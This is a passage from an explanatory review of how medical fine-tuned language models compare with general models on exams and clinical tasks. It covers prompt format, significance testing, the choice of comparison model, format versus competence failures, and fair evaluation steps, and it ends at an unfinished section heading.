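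Leaving out significance tests can have a similar effect. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, won on 12.5% of image question sets when Jeong and colleagues required a significant difference, and on 62.5% when they counted any higher score. Each model had its own prompt in both cases.

Together, the two shortcuts reverse the overall result. The medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge questions without examples, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Counting every tie as a win or a loss would explain some of this increase. If the ties on knowledge questions had split evenly, the share of wins would have been about 37%, so the shared prompt probably caused much of the remaining increase.

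Unreadable answers explain only part of why a shared prompt hurts the general model. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with constrained decoding, which let the models output only an option letter, and the same two shortcuts still raised the share of wins on knowledge questions from 16.9% to 68.0%. Splitting the ties evenly would have given about 51%.

According to Jeong and colleagues, none of the seven publications or releases that introduced these medical text models tested for statistical significance, and three did not compare the medical model with the model it was built from. Published prompts were also often incomplete. Jeong and colleagues searched for a better prompt format for Meditron because they could not reliably reproduce its reported results with the one in its developers' code.

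### What happens when the format is forced

The table shows how often the medical models won, tied and lost when each model had its own prompt. In the "free writing" column, the software looked for an answer option in the model's response and counted the response as wrong if it matched more than one. In the "letters only" column, constrained decoding guaranteed a readable answer. Each case is one pair of models on one question set. The knowledge rows leave out the three Med42 models because their developers had trained them on questions from these exams.

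| Questions | Worked examples | Free writing: win / tie / loss (%) | Letters only: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

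The bottom row shows the study's best-known result, that medical models lost 56.7% of cases on clinical notes (17 losses, 8 wins and 5 ties in 30 cases). Full-length notes left no room for examples in most models' input, so this row covers only three of the eight sets of clinical-note questions. Two are about what an abbreviation stands for, and the third is about whether one statement follows from another. The row above includes whole discharge summaries, so the difference between the two rows is not due only to adding examples.

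On medical knowledge questions, forcing the answer format cut the medical models' losses from 31 to 13 of 89 cases without examples in the prompt, and from 34 to 13 with three examples. Many of the original losses therefore came from how the models wrote their answers.

But the medical models still had no clear lead. Their wins rose from 8 to 15 without examples and fell from 11 to 10 with them. Forcing the models to answer with a letter turned most of their losses into ties rather than wins, which suggests that bad formatting had not been hiding a broad advantage in medical knowledge. Formatting helps explain why these models scored below their starting models, but their lack of a clear lead needs another explanation. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models already knew much of the material, since common pretraining collections often include PubMed.

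This argument has limits. A model that may output only a letter can't reason in writing before it answers, so the test would miss any advantage from medical fine-tuning that depends on written reasoning. A tie also doesn't prove that two models are equally good, because some of the knowledge sets have fewer than 150 test questions and a real difference of several points could go undetected.

Individual models also changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. With three examples, Meditron-7B lost on 76.9% of the knowledge sets when it wrote freely and on none when it could output only letters. Losses for BioMedGPT-LM-7B, a medical model built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fell from 92.3% to 23.1%. BioMistral changed the other way, winning on 46.2% of the sets in free writing but only 7.7% with letters only, so most of its apparent lead over Mistral depended on how the two models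 wrote their answers rather than on medical knowledge.

On clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models still lost 13 of 30 cases when every answer was readable, so unreadable answers can't explain those losses.

Jeong and colleagues also removed the difference in format by using LoRA to train both models in each pair on each dataset's own training questions. After this training, the medical models won 53.8% of the knowledge cases and lost none, but their accuracy was only 1.6 points higher on average. On clinical notes, 90.7% of cases were ties. Medical training therefore seems to have given the models a small advantage on exam knowledge, which appeared once both models in a pair had been trained on the task. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones such as MedGemma.

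### Choosing the opponent

The gap between a medical model and any general model has two parts:

medical − opponent = (medical − starting model) + (starting model − opponent).

The score gap between a medical model and its opponent combines the effect of medical training with any gap between the medical model's starting model and the opponent. That second gap is zero if the opponent is the starting model. Otherwise it can come from differences in age, size, pretraining data and instruction tuning, and it may be larger than the effect of medical training.

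What a comparison can measure depends on the opponent, as two studies of OpenBioLLM-8B show. Jeong and colleagues compared it with its starting model, Llama-3-8B, which was only pretrained. Because Llama-3-8B had no instruction tuning to lose, this comparison can't reveal a loss of instruction following. In a separate study of clinical tasks, Dada and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only this second comparison can show that OpenBioLLM-8B follows instructions less well than an instruction-tuned general model of the same generation. That difference matters to a hospital choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show that medical training caused OpenBioLLM-8B to lose any ability.

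Clinical Camel raises the same difficulty. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared its 13-billion-parameter version with Llama-2-13B-Chat, but Jeong and colleagues list the pretrained-only Llama-2-70B as the starting model for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the smaller version also started from a pretrained-only model, part of its deficit reflects the chat training that Meta gave Llama-2-13B-Chat.

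A pretrained-only opponent can also make a medical model look better than it is. On clinical notes without examples in the prompt, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical Camel beat Llama-2-70B, the pretrained-only model they were built from, on 75.0% and 87.5% of the question sets and lost on none. Both medical models' training data included text in the form of conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that these gains may be overestimates, because Llama-2-70B may not answer reliably without examples. Clinical Camel won just as often when answers were restricted to letters, so missing answers can't fully explain its gains. Its training may have taught it to understand requests as well as format replies, and the comparison can't separate either skill from medical knowledge.

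The largest test of medical models on clinical text includes both exact and inexact pairs. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. For each task, every model received the same instruction, and responses in the wrong format counted as invalid. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is an average across tasks. The scores below are for prompts without examples.

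| Medical model | Score | General model | Score | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-70B-chat | 32.3 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 39.1 | The general model is from a later generation |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 39.1 | The general model is a later version |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0 | Same version and size |
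| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.6 | Same family and size |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | Gemma-3-27B | 39.9 | Same family and size |

The first two rows show that a hospital would do better on these tasks with the newer general model, but not that medical training lowered the score. Each gap also includes the effect of whatever Meta changed between versions, which could raise or lower the score. Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-70B, but the later Llama-4-Scout scored only 35.1.

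The last three rows come closer to isolating the effect of medical training, but their results differ. The smaller UltraMedical model scores far below its general counterpart, while the HuatuoGPT and MedGemma models are within a point of theirs. MedGemma's small lead is not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models lag because of outdated starting models, training text that comes from textbooks and papers instead of health records, and too narrow a range of training tasks. All three explanations are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't vary them separately.

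Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and some medical models gained the most. OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1, while DeepSeek-R1, a leading general model, rose from 44.2 to 51.4. The examples therefore narrowed the gap between OpenBioLLM-8B and DeepSeek-R1 from 30.0 points to 18.3. Because the examples show a model both the required format and how to do the task, we can't tell from the overall scores which of the two OpenBioLLM-8B had been missing.

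Apart from MedGemma-27B, which often came second, the medical models in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* did not outperform several of the general ones. The paper notes that the models also differed in architecture and training scale, so the results are not evidence that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

### Comparing finished products

Matching is hardest when the opponents are commercial products. A clinical assistant may combine a language model with a search of medical literature, hidden instructions and a page layout designed for doctors. If the company doesn't disclose the model, outsiders can't identify its starting model or even tell whether it had any medical fine-tuning.

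In June 2026, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that they compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The researchers asked all five systems 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, and three AI models judged the answers. After criticism from reviewers, they added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians rated every response without knowing which system had written it.

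The general models outscored the medical tools on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores for the two public benchmarks. On MedQA, Gemini reached 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

Both companies objected. One serious criticism, which the peer reviewers also raised, is that the general models may have seen the public benchmark questions and answers during training. This is less of a problem for the physicians' questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that an overall ranking by physicians favours general models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest,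 saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

A second study soon reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote each one. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

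This study has its own weaknesses. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the physicians. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, although the product also led among those who did not. It also led by a smaller margin on a sample of HealthBench questions, so the source of the questions can't fully explain its lead. Length affected the ratings as well. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one.

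The two studies used different questions, judges and model versions, any of which could have changed the result. The judges may matter a great deal. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models usually picked the same best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

Neither result measures the effect of medical fine-tuning. OpenEvidence could win because it searches better sources or lose because its answers are too brief, regardless of how its model was trained. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users.

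The type of question can also change which product leads. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. Baichuan-M4 led on standardised clinical scenarios, while OpenEvidence led on real-world ones, where it scored 0.447, compared with 0.363 on the standardised set. The researchers used OpenEvidence through its website and tested the other models under different conditions, and they decline to draw any conclusion about medical systems as a class.

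## Whether medical models fail clinical tasks through format or through competence

Suppose a hospital asks two models to read a discharge summary and return the diagnosis codes for billing. The first names every diagnosis correctly in prose but gives no codes. The second returns a correctly formatted list of codes, but half of them don't exist. Both score badly, the first mainly because of its formatting and the second because it made up codes.

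A medical model may score low on clinical tasks because it knows the answer but doesn't present it as instructed, or because medical training damaged its knowledge or reasoning. On multiple-choice exams, an evaluator can at least count the responses that contain no option letter. Clinical tasks often call for summaries or lists, and researchers seldom report how many of those responses failed only because of their format.

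### Twelve medical models on six clinical tasks

Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* They tested twelve medical models and their general counterparts on CLUE, a set of six clinical tasks they assembled.

Three of the tasks have short inputs. In MedNLI, the model reads a sentence from a clinical note and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In MeQSum, it shortens a health question from a member of the public. In Problem Summary, it lists a patient's current problems from part of a clinical note.

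The other three tasks have long inputs. LongHealth consists of questions about fictional patient records, and its inputs average more than 5,000 words. In MeDiSumQA, the model answers a patient's questions about a discharge summary. In MeDiSumCode, it assigns codes from ICD-10, a classification of diseases with more than 70,000 codes. The two original Meditron models can't take inputs this long, so they did only the short tasks.

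Eleven of the twelve medical models lost points on at least one task, and four lost points on all six. The exam column below gives the average change already reported for MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and the next two columns give the average change on CLUE. All changes are in points.

| Medical model | Exams | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | +6.1 | −7.1 | not tested | 1 of 3 |
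| Meditron-70B | +3.6 | −4.6 | not tested | 2 of 3 |
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | 3 of 6 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Internist.ai 7B | no figure | −2.1 | +5.5 | 3 of 6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 | 5 of 6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Med42-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 | 3 of 6 |
| Med42-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Aloe-8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 | 6 of 6 |
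| Meditron3-8B | no figure | −2.8 | −15.0 | 6 of 6 |
| Meditron3-70B | no figure | −2.2 | −8.5 | 6 of 6 |

(The paper's text gives different figures for Med42-8B, but its task-by-task scores agree with those here.)

Gains on exams were a poor predictor of gains on clinical tasks. Eight of the nine models with exam figures improved on exams, but only three of those eight improved on the short clinical tasks and only two on the long ones.

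The count of medical models that scored lower is less reliable than the averages because it includes even tiny differences. Aloe-8B scored only 0.1 points lower on MedNLI, which is one or two of the 1,425 questions. Two of the comparisons are also inexact, because OpenBioLLM-8B and Internist.ai started from pretrained-only models but were compared with instruction-tuned ones.

BioMistral-7B-DARE, the only model that gained on all six tasks, was made by merging BioMistral with the model it was trained from. Unmerged BioMistral lost 2.0 to 3.3 points on MedNLI, LongHealth and MeDiSumQA, while the merged model gained on all three, though by half a point or less on two of them. Merging adds no medical training, so those losses probably did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. The merged model still scored below Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the next general release from the same company, on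 every task. Dada and colleagues infer that better general training helped more than medical training did.

Style can also lower a score on the summary tasks. Dada and colleagues score summaries largely by how many words, phrases and medical terms they share with a reference text. If the reference has 10 words and a model writes 60 that include all 10, its recall is 1 but its precision is only 10/60, so its F1 is 0.29. A 10-word answer with only five of the reference words would score 0.50.

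Mixtral-8x7B, a general model, scored 80.1 on MedNLI but only 13.8 on MeQSum, less than half the score of the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Mixtral is unlikely to have understood the health questions less well than the smaller model, so the way it wrote its summaries is a more likely cause. This could also explain some of the medical models' losses on summaries, such as OpenBioLLM-70B's 11.0-point loss on Problem Summary.

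### What the medical models got wrong

Dada and colleagues found failures of both format and competence. Some medical models repeated the same tokens until the output was incoherent, and some ignored instructions, particularly on long inputs. Medical models also answered questions when the record held no answer, and they invented ICD-10 codes. Of these failures, the paper measures only the unsupported answers and the invalid codes, so it can't show how many points the models lost through repetition and ignored instructions.

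LongHealth has three parts. In the first, the model answers questions about a long record. In the second, irrelevant documents are added. In the third, the record doesn't contain the answer, and the model should recognise this. The table gives the change in score, in points, from the general model to the medical one. The figures for the first two parts follow from the published averages by subtraction.

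| Medical model | LongHealth, answer present (average of two parts) | LongHealth, answer missing | Valid ICD-10 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | −7.0 | +4.2 | +17.3 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | +0.3 | +1.0 | +18.8 |
| Internist.ai 7B | −1.5 | +45.6 | +16.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | −27.8 | −40.1 | −10.8 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −1.8 | −28.8 | −20.3 |
| Med42-8B | +4.9 | −12.7 | −6.8 |
| Med42-70B | −1.5 | −79.2 | −15.4 |
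| Aloe-8B | −2.4 | −22.6 | −17.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | −3.9 | −52.2 | −49.2 |
| Meditron3-70B | −2.7 | −54.6 | −4.8 |

If loops or unreadable answers had caused the LongHealth losses, scores should have fallen on all three parts, as they did for OpenBioLLM-8B. The other six models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 did almost as well as before, or better, when the record contained the answer. Nearly all their losses came from questions that the record couldn't answer. Med42-70B recognised a missing answer about 13% of the time, compared with about 92% for its general counterpart.

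Exam training may be one cause, since an exam question always has a correct option to pick. But Internist.ai's large gain shows that medical training doesn't have to produce this habit. The failure is partly one of instruction following, because the model ignores a reply that the task allows. It is also a substantive error for a clinician, because the model reports something that isn't in the record.

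The invented codes are also hard to classify, because the validity check rejects both badly written codes and non-existent ones, so the score combines errors of form and content. Dada and colleagues' examples show models counting upward from one code to the next, which can produce codes that look right but have no basis in the patient's record. The counting also resembles a repetition loop, so it may come from unstable output rather than forgotten codes.

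*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) tested an overlapping set of models on the same six tasks and on published case challenges. It shares authors and many identical scores with the CLUE study, so it does not independently confirm the CLUE results. Its 2024 preprint, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, lists the separate measures behind each average, including those for medical coding. About 74% of OpenBioLLM-70B's codes were valid, compared with 94% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and its F1 for exactly correct codes was 7.4, compared with 19.7. Its share of valid codes was about a fifth lower but its F1 was more than half lower, so the medical model probably also chose valid but incorrect codes more often.

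Dorfner and colleagues also conclude that medical models hallucinate more. For BioMistral-7B, this depends on which model it is compared with. It recognised a missing answer only 7.8% of the time, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 did so 42.5% of the time. But BioMistral was built from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and did slightly better than that model on the same questions, so its tendency to invent answers predates the medical training.

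### Scores lower than guessing

A score far below chance can reveal a format failure even when nobody has counted the unreadable responses. Meditron-7B scored 2.4 on MedNLI. Dorfner and colleagues list the same result as accuracy, so the model got about 34 of 1,425 questions right. Guessing at random among the three labels would get about 475 right.

Lack of medical knowledge can't explain this, because a model that knew nothing but always gave a label would do far better. To score 2.4% with readable answers, Meditron-7B would have had to avoid the correct label almost every time, and it could hardly do that without knowing which label was correct. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guessing, then in the earlier formula S = r × a,

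r = 0.024 / a ≤ 0.024 / (1/3) ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of its responses would then have contained a label the software could read. This is an inference from the score, since neither study reports how many responses the software failed to read.

The starting model, Llama-2-7B, scored 29.5%, which is also below a third by more than chance would easily explain. It too may have given some unreadable answers and guessed at the rest, so Meditron-7B's 27-point fall is almost no evidence about its medical knowledge. Meditron-7B scored higher than Llama-2-7B on the two summary tasks, which require no label.

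The case challenges support this reading. Dorfner and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions about cases published in two medical journals. Three medical models, Meditron-7B, MedAlpaca-7B and PMC-Llama-7B, produced no comprehensible output with the first prompt. Even after the researchers moved the case description to the end of the prompt for these models, Meditron-7B correctly answered only 4.9% of the 347 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and PMC-Llama-7B only 2.3%. The questions had at most ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10%.

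Less extreme scores are ambiguous. On the same questions, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. Unreadable answers, weaker knowledge or both could produce that gap. The 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM scored 74.1%, almost the same as its general counterpart's 74.6%. Only the larger OpenBioLLM was built on an instruction-tuned model, which may help explain why its gap was smaller.

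A strong preference for one answer can also push a score below the guessing rate. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) gave models yes/no health questions together with a document that supported the correct answer. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general model, scored 28.6% because of bias rather than unreadable output. It answered yes most of the time, but the correct answer was no in 73.5% of cases. Such a bias could explain Meditron-7B's MedNLI score only if one of the three labels were correct in just 2% of the questions, which is very unlikely.

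### Error counts from drug research

Two studies from the University of Copenhagen counted formatting errors directly. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to design studies of drug use and drug effects, based on the titles of 46 real studies. For each title, the models proposed nine elements, such as whom to include and how long to follow them, and justified each choice. The researchers compared the answers with the original study plans.

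The two medical models' most common fault was writing irrelevant questions of their own, which they did 189 times. They gave no justification 105 times, wrote overlong answers 36 times and departed from the intended procedure 11 times. Zhang and colleagues regard the first two faults as failures to follow instructions rather than gaps in knowledge.

The justification ratings show how much the treatment of missing answers can matter. Experts rated justifications from 1 to 5, but only when there was something to assess. They could rate 67.5% of the expected answers from the general models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 14.7% of those from the medical models.

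| Treatment of missing justifications | General models | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.56 | 4.16 |
| Count them as failures | 3.40 | 1.47 |
| Assume the best possible rating | 4.70 | 4.88 |

The two groups look similar when missing answers are left out, but counting those answers as failures makes the medical models look nearly useless. The few justifications the medical models wrote may also come from easier questions, so 4.16 could overstate what they know.

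The medical models' answers were also less relevant, with a median score of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the general models. Both groups had relevance scores for about 85% of the expected answers, so missing answers can't explain the gap. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, gave these scores, but two human experts agreed with all 347 that they checked. The gap isn't evidence that medical training did harm, because the medical models, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, were far smaller than the general models.

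*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small medical models on 150 reports of suspected side effects. The models had to judge how likely it was that the drug or vaccine had caused the event. The best combination of model, prompting style and assessment method used the Naranjo scale, which breaks the judgement into ten scored questions, and agreed with experts on the final category in about 64% of cases. When the same model and prompting style were used with the assessment method from the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre, agreement dropped to 23.3%.

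Many of the errors were failures of form. Models copied parts of the prompt, strayed from the instructions or wrote both sides of a conversation. With the worst combination, only 2% to 4% of the 150 cases were free of procedural errors, and nearly all lacked a justification.

But even the best combination, which made far fewer such errors, often disagreed with the experts' medical judgements about whether something else could have caused the event and whether the timing fitted. The 64% may also overstate the model's competence, since most cases fell into the "possible" category and a model could agree often just by choosing that category. Heckmann and colleagues report that their models did better than general models in an earlier study, but they ran no general model on these reports.

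### Evidence that the ability itself declines

Some of the best evidence of a real loss of competence comes from simple numerical tasks. For *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,624 questions about patients' vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. Some require finding one value or doing a short calculation. Others ask when a reading was highest or first crossed a threshold, or how many records meet a condition. The table shows the percent accuracy of each general model and the medical model made from it, with the records presented as structured data.

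| General model → medical model | Find a value | Calculate | Find the time | Count records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B → MedGemma-4B | 100.0 → 97.5 | 79.2 → 71.3 | 63.5 → 1.6 | 41.8 → 15.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi | 98.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 22.0 | 53.3 → 29.5 | 55.2 → 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Meditron3-Qwen2.5 | 100.0 → 98.3 | 89.2 → 83.3 | 67.4 → 36.3 | 60.2 → 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Meditron3-8B | 95.0 → 75.8 | 60.8 → 43.3 | 18.4 → 2.4 | 15.9 → 15.4 |
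| Llama-3.1-8B → UltraMedical-8B | 95.0 → 89.6 | 60.8 → 66.7 | 18.4 → 27.2 | 15.9 → 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 95.0 → 97.1 | 60.8 → 59.8 | 18.4 → 49.6 | 15.9 → 35.3 |

Models had to reason step by step, finish with a short JSON record and match the correct answer exactly, so format could still affect these scores. The counting questions help separate format from competence because their answers are plain numbers in the same JSON format as the answers to the value-finding questions. MedGemma-4B got 97.5% of the value-finding questions right, so it could produce the record, yet its counting accuracy was 26 points below Gemma's. This suggests weaker reasoning, but longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to omit the final record, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report what share of responses couldn't be parsed.

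The near-zero scores for finding a time look more like a format problem. The answer must be a date and time in one exact layout. No patient has more than 50 records, and most have far fewer, so a model that picked a record at random and copied its time correctly would be right at least 2% of the time, and usually more often. MedGemma-4B scored lower than that, at 1.6%. MediPhi's drop is harder to interpret because the paper labels the model MediPhi started from as running in a reasoning mode, which may have given that model an advantage.

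Two medical models whose training included worked reasoning, UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, did much better than Llama-3.1 at finding times and counting. When the same measurements appeared in the wording of real clinical notes, HuatuoGPT-o1 kept only a small lead over Llama-3.1 on those two tasks, and UltraMedical fell behind it (18.9% against 25.5% for finding times, and 15.4% against 20.9% for counting). Medical training can therefore improve a skill in one layout without making it reliable in another.

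UltraMedical also did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under likelihood scoring, which can't produce an unreadable answer. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested both models on terms from patient records. UltraMedical scored 74.1% and Llama 76.1% when choosing the right definition from five, a difference that could be chance. When deciding whether a term was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand, UltraMedical scored 53.1% and Llama 58.8%, a significant difference.

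The cause seems to be a shift in judgement more than a loss of knowledge. UltraMedical alone was wrong on 368 jargon questions, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term, such as "tablet", jargon. Keng and Sun then recovered 3.0 points, about half the gap, by changing how much the model's internal components contributed to its answers, without retraining it. But a format effect isn't completely ruled out. The paper's formulas treat A as "jargon" and B as "not jargon", and if the letters were never swapped, a general preference for A would produce the same pattern of errors.

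These results fit those of Jeong and colleagues, whose medical models still lost some clinical-note comparisons when they could output only option letters.

However, medical training doesn't always weaken a model's use of clinical text. In *HealthContradict*, Meditron3-8B scored 91.1% when it had a document supporting the correct answer, while its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 70.0%. Meditron3-8B had lost 20 points on LongHealth, but almost all of that loss came from questions with no answer in the record. Every HealthContradict question has an answer. Part of Meditron3-8B's lead may also come from a problem with Llama-3.1, which scored higher with no document (77.9%) and would have scored 73.5% by always answering no.

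### Whether format belongs in the score

Some evaluators may object to separating format from competence. Hospital software can't use a correct diagnosis in the wrong field, and an insurer may reject a claim because of one misformatted billing code. On this view, a model that can't produce the required structure can't do the job, and a score that ignores formatting errors overstates how useful the model is.

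Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, measured how common such failures are. Three small general models each received 320 invented cases and had to return a structured record for each, containing ICD-10 codes, five-digit CPT codes (which American providers use for billing), and fields modelled on HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Although the prompt stated the rules and included two examples, only 85.9% to 91.6% of the records passed every check.

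Of 106 faulty records, 102 failed on format, with a value outside the permitted list or in the wrong pattern. One model wrote "BD", a common international abbreviation for twice a day, where the system accepted only the American "BID". Another wrote "CPT_74140" instead of "74140". The software would reject both, though a clinician would understand them. None of the three models had medical fine-tuning, so these failures show why format matters in a hospital but not how medical training affects formatting.

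The objection is right about deployment. A hospital choosing a finished system needs a usable score, which counts a response only if it is both correct and in the required form. But to find out whether medical training taught the model any medicine, a researcher needs a knowledge score, which counts correct content however the model expresses it. For the medical models of Zhang and colleagues, 1.47 is close to a usable score for their justifications. The 4.16 is a rough estimate of a knowledge score, and a poor one because so many answers were missing.

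Developers need scores for both format and competence because the remedies differ. Shen used a program to list each record's faults and asked the same model to correct them, up to three times. Compliance rose from 89.0% to 99.0% overall, with an average of at most 1.2 model calls per case. A hospital may be able to fix a medical model without retraining if the model's only fault is one that a checking program can describe, but this process would not teach the model which diagnosis is correct.

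The argument from hospital software also applies only to formats that hospitals use. It justifies penalising a model for an invalid billing code, but not for leaving out "Answer: B", because no clinical system needs an exam letter.

Passing a format check can hide a substantive error. Shen's program checks the pattern of a code but not whether the code exists, so it could accept invented codes like those Dada and colleagues found. It also requires the model to state that someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions. A model that truthfully answered "false" would fail, and the repair prompt would push it to answer "true". In one case that never passed, the dose was in milligrams per kilogram per hour, a unit missing from the permitted list. To pass, the model would have had to change the unit, and possibly the dose.

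## How to compare a medical model fairly with a general one

A fair comparison measures a model's medical knowledge separately from its ability to answer in the required form, and puts equal effort into both models. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them. Choosing prompts and reading responses by hand take the most work, while several other steps need only a few minutes of computing.

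### Setting up the test

An evaluator should first decide whether the comparison calls for a knowledge score, which credits correct answers in any form, or a usable score, which credits only correct answers in the required form. The evaluator must decide before anyone sees the scores, because afterwards it is easy to report whichever score favours the preferred model.

A comparison meant to show the effect of medical training should include the starting model, because other models differ from the medical model in more than medical training. If the starting model was only pretrained, the evaluator should add an instruction-tuned model of the same size and generation. A hospital should also test the best general model it could afford to use. Each extra model requires another full run of the test.

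Every model should run with its own chat template, since unfamiliar markers can cause rambling that looks like a loss of skill. Developers usually publish the template with the model, so this takes minutes. Evaluators should still print and read one complete prompt per model, because a template can add text they didn't write. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues wrote no system instructions for their test on clinical cases, but the Apertus models' template inserted a default message about the model's identity.

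The token limit also needs to be high enough for models to finish their responses. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, limited each response to 32,000 tokens. MiroThinker 1.5, a general model that reasons at length, hit that limit in 13% of its evaluations, and a newer version of MedGemma-4B did so in 2%. A response cut off by the limit often has no final answer, so evaluators should count these responses separately from formatting errors. Raising the limit increases computing time, mostly on the longest responses.

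### Choosing prompts with equal effort

Researchers should test each model with the prompt that works best for it, choosing from the same candidate prompts and using the same validation questions for every model. With 500 validation questions, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the top score among many prompts is partly due to luck. The final test must therefore use different questions to measure how well the chosen prompt works.

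This step takes the most computing time. Jeong and colleagues ran 110 trials for each model and question set, and each trial took 5 to 15 minutes on two or four graphics processors, for a total of 9 to 28 hours. Trying only their eleven formats, without examples, would take about one to three hours at the same speed.

Large benchmarks use a shared prompt because searching for a separate prompt for each model would take too many trials. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on 19 automatically scored benchmarks, and a prompt search of this size for every pairing of model and benchmark would have needed about 127,000 trials. They instead chose one prompt per benchmark, preferring the original wording where it existed. That is a reasonable compromise for a broad ranking, but comparing a medical model with its starting model involves only two models, so the search is feasible.

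The score used to choose the prompt should match what the comparison is meant to test. Choosing the prompt with the highest strict score favours well-formatted answers, which suits a test of usable output. Lenient scoring is better for a test of knowledge.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can also affect a model's answers. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. On one small test, the gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the test without shuffling, the gap was only 0.02, so most of the variation came from the order. A fair comparison should use the same shuffled orders for both models, and each additional order requires another full run.

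### Scoring and checking the answers

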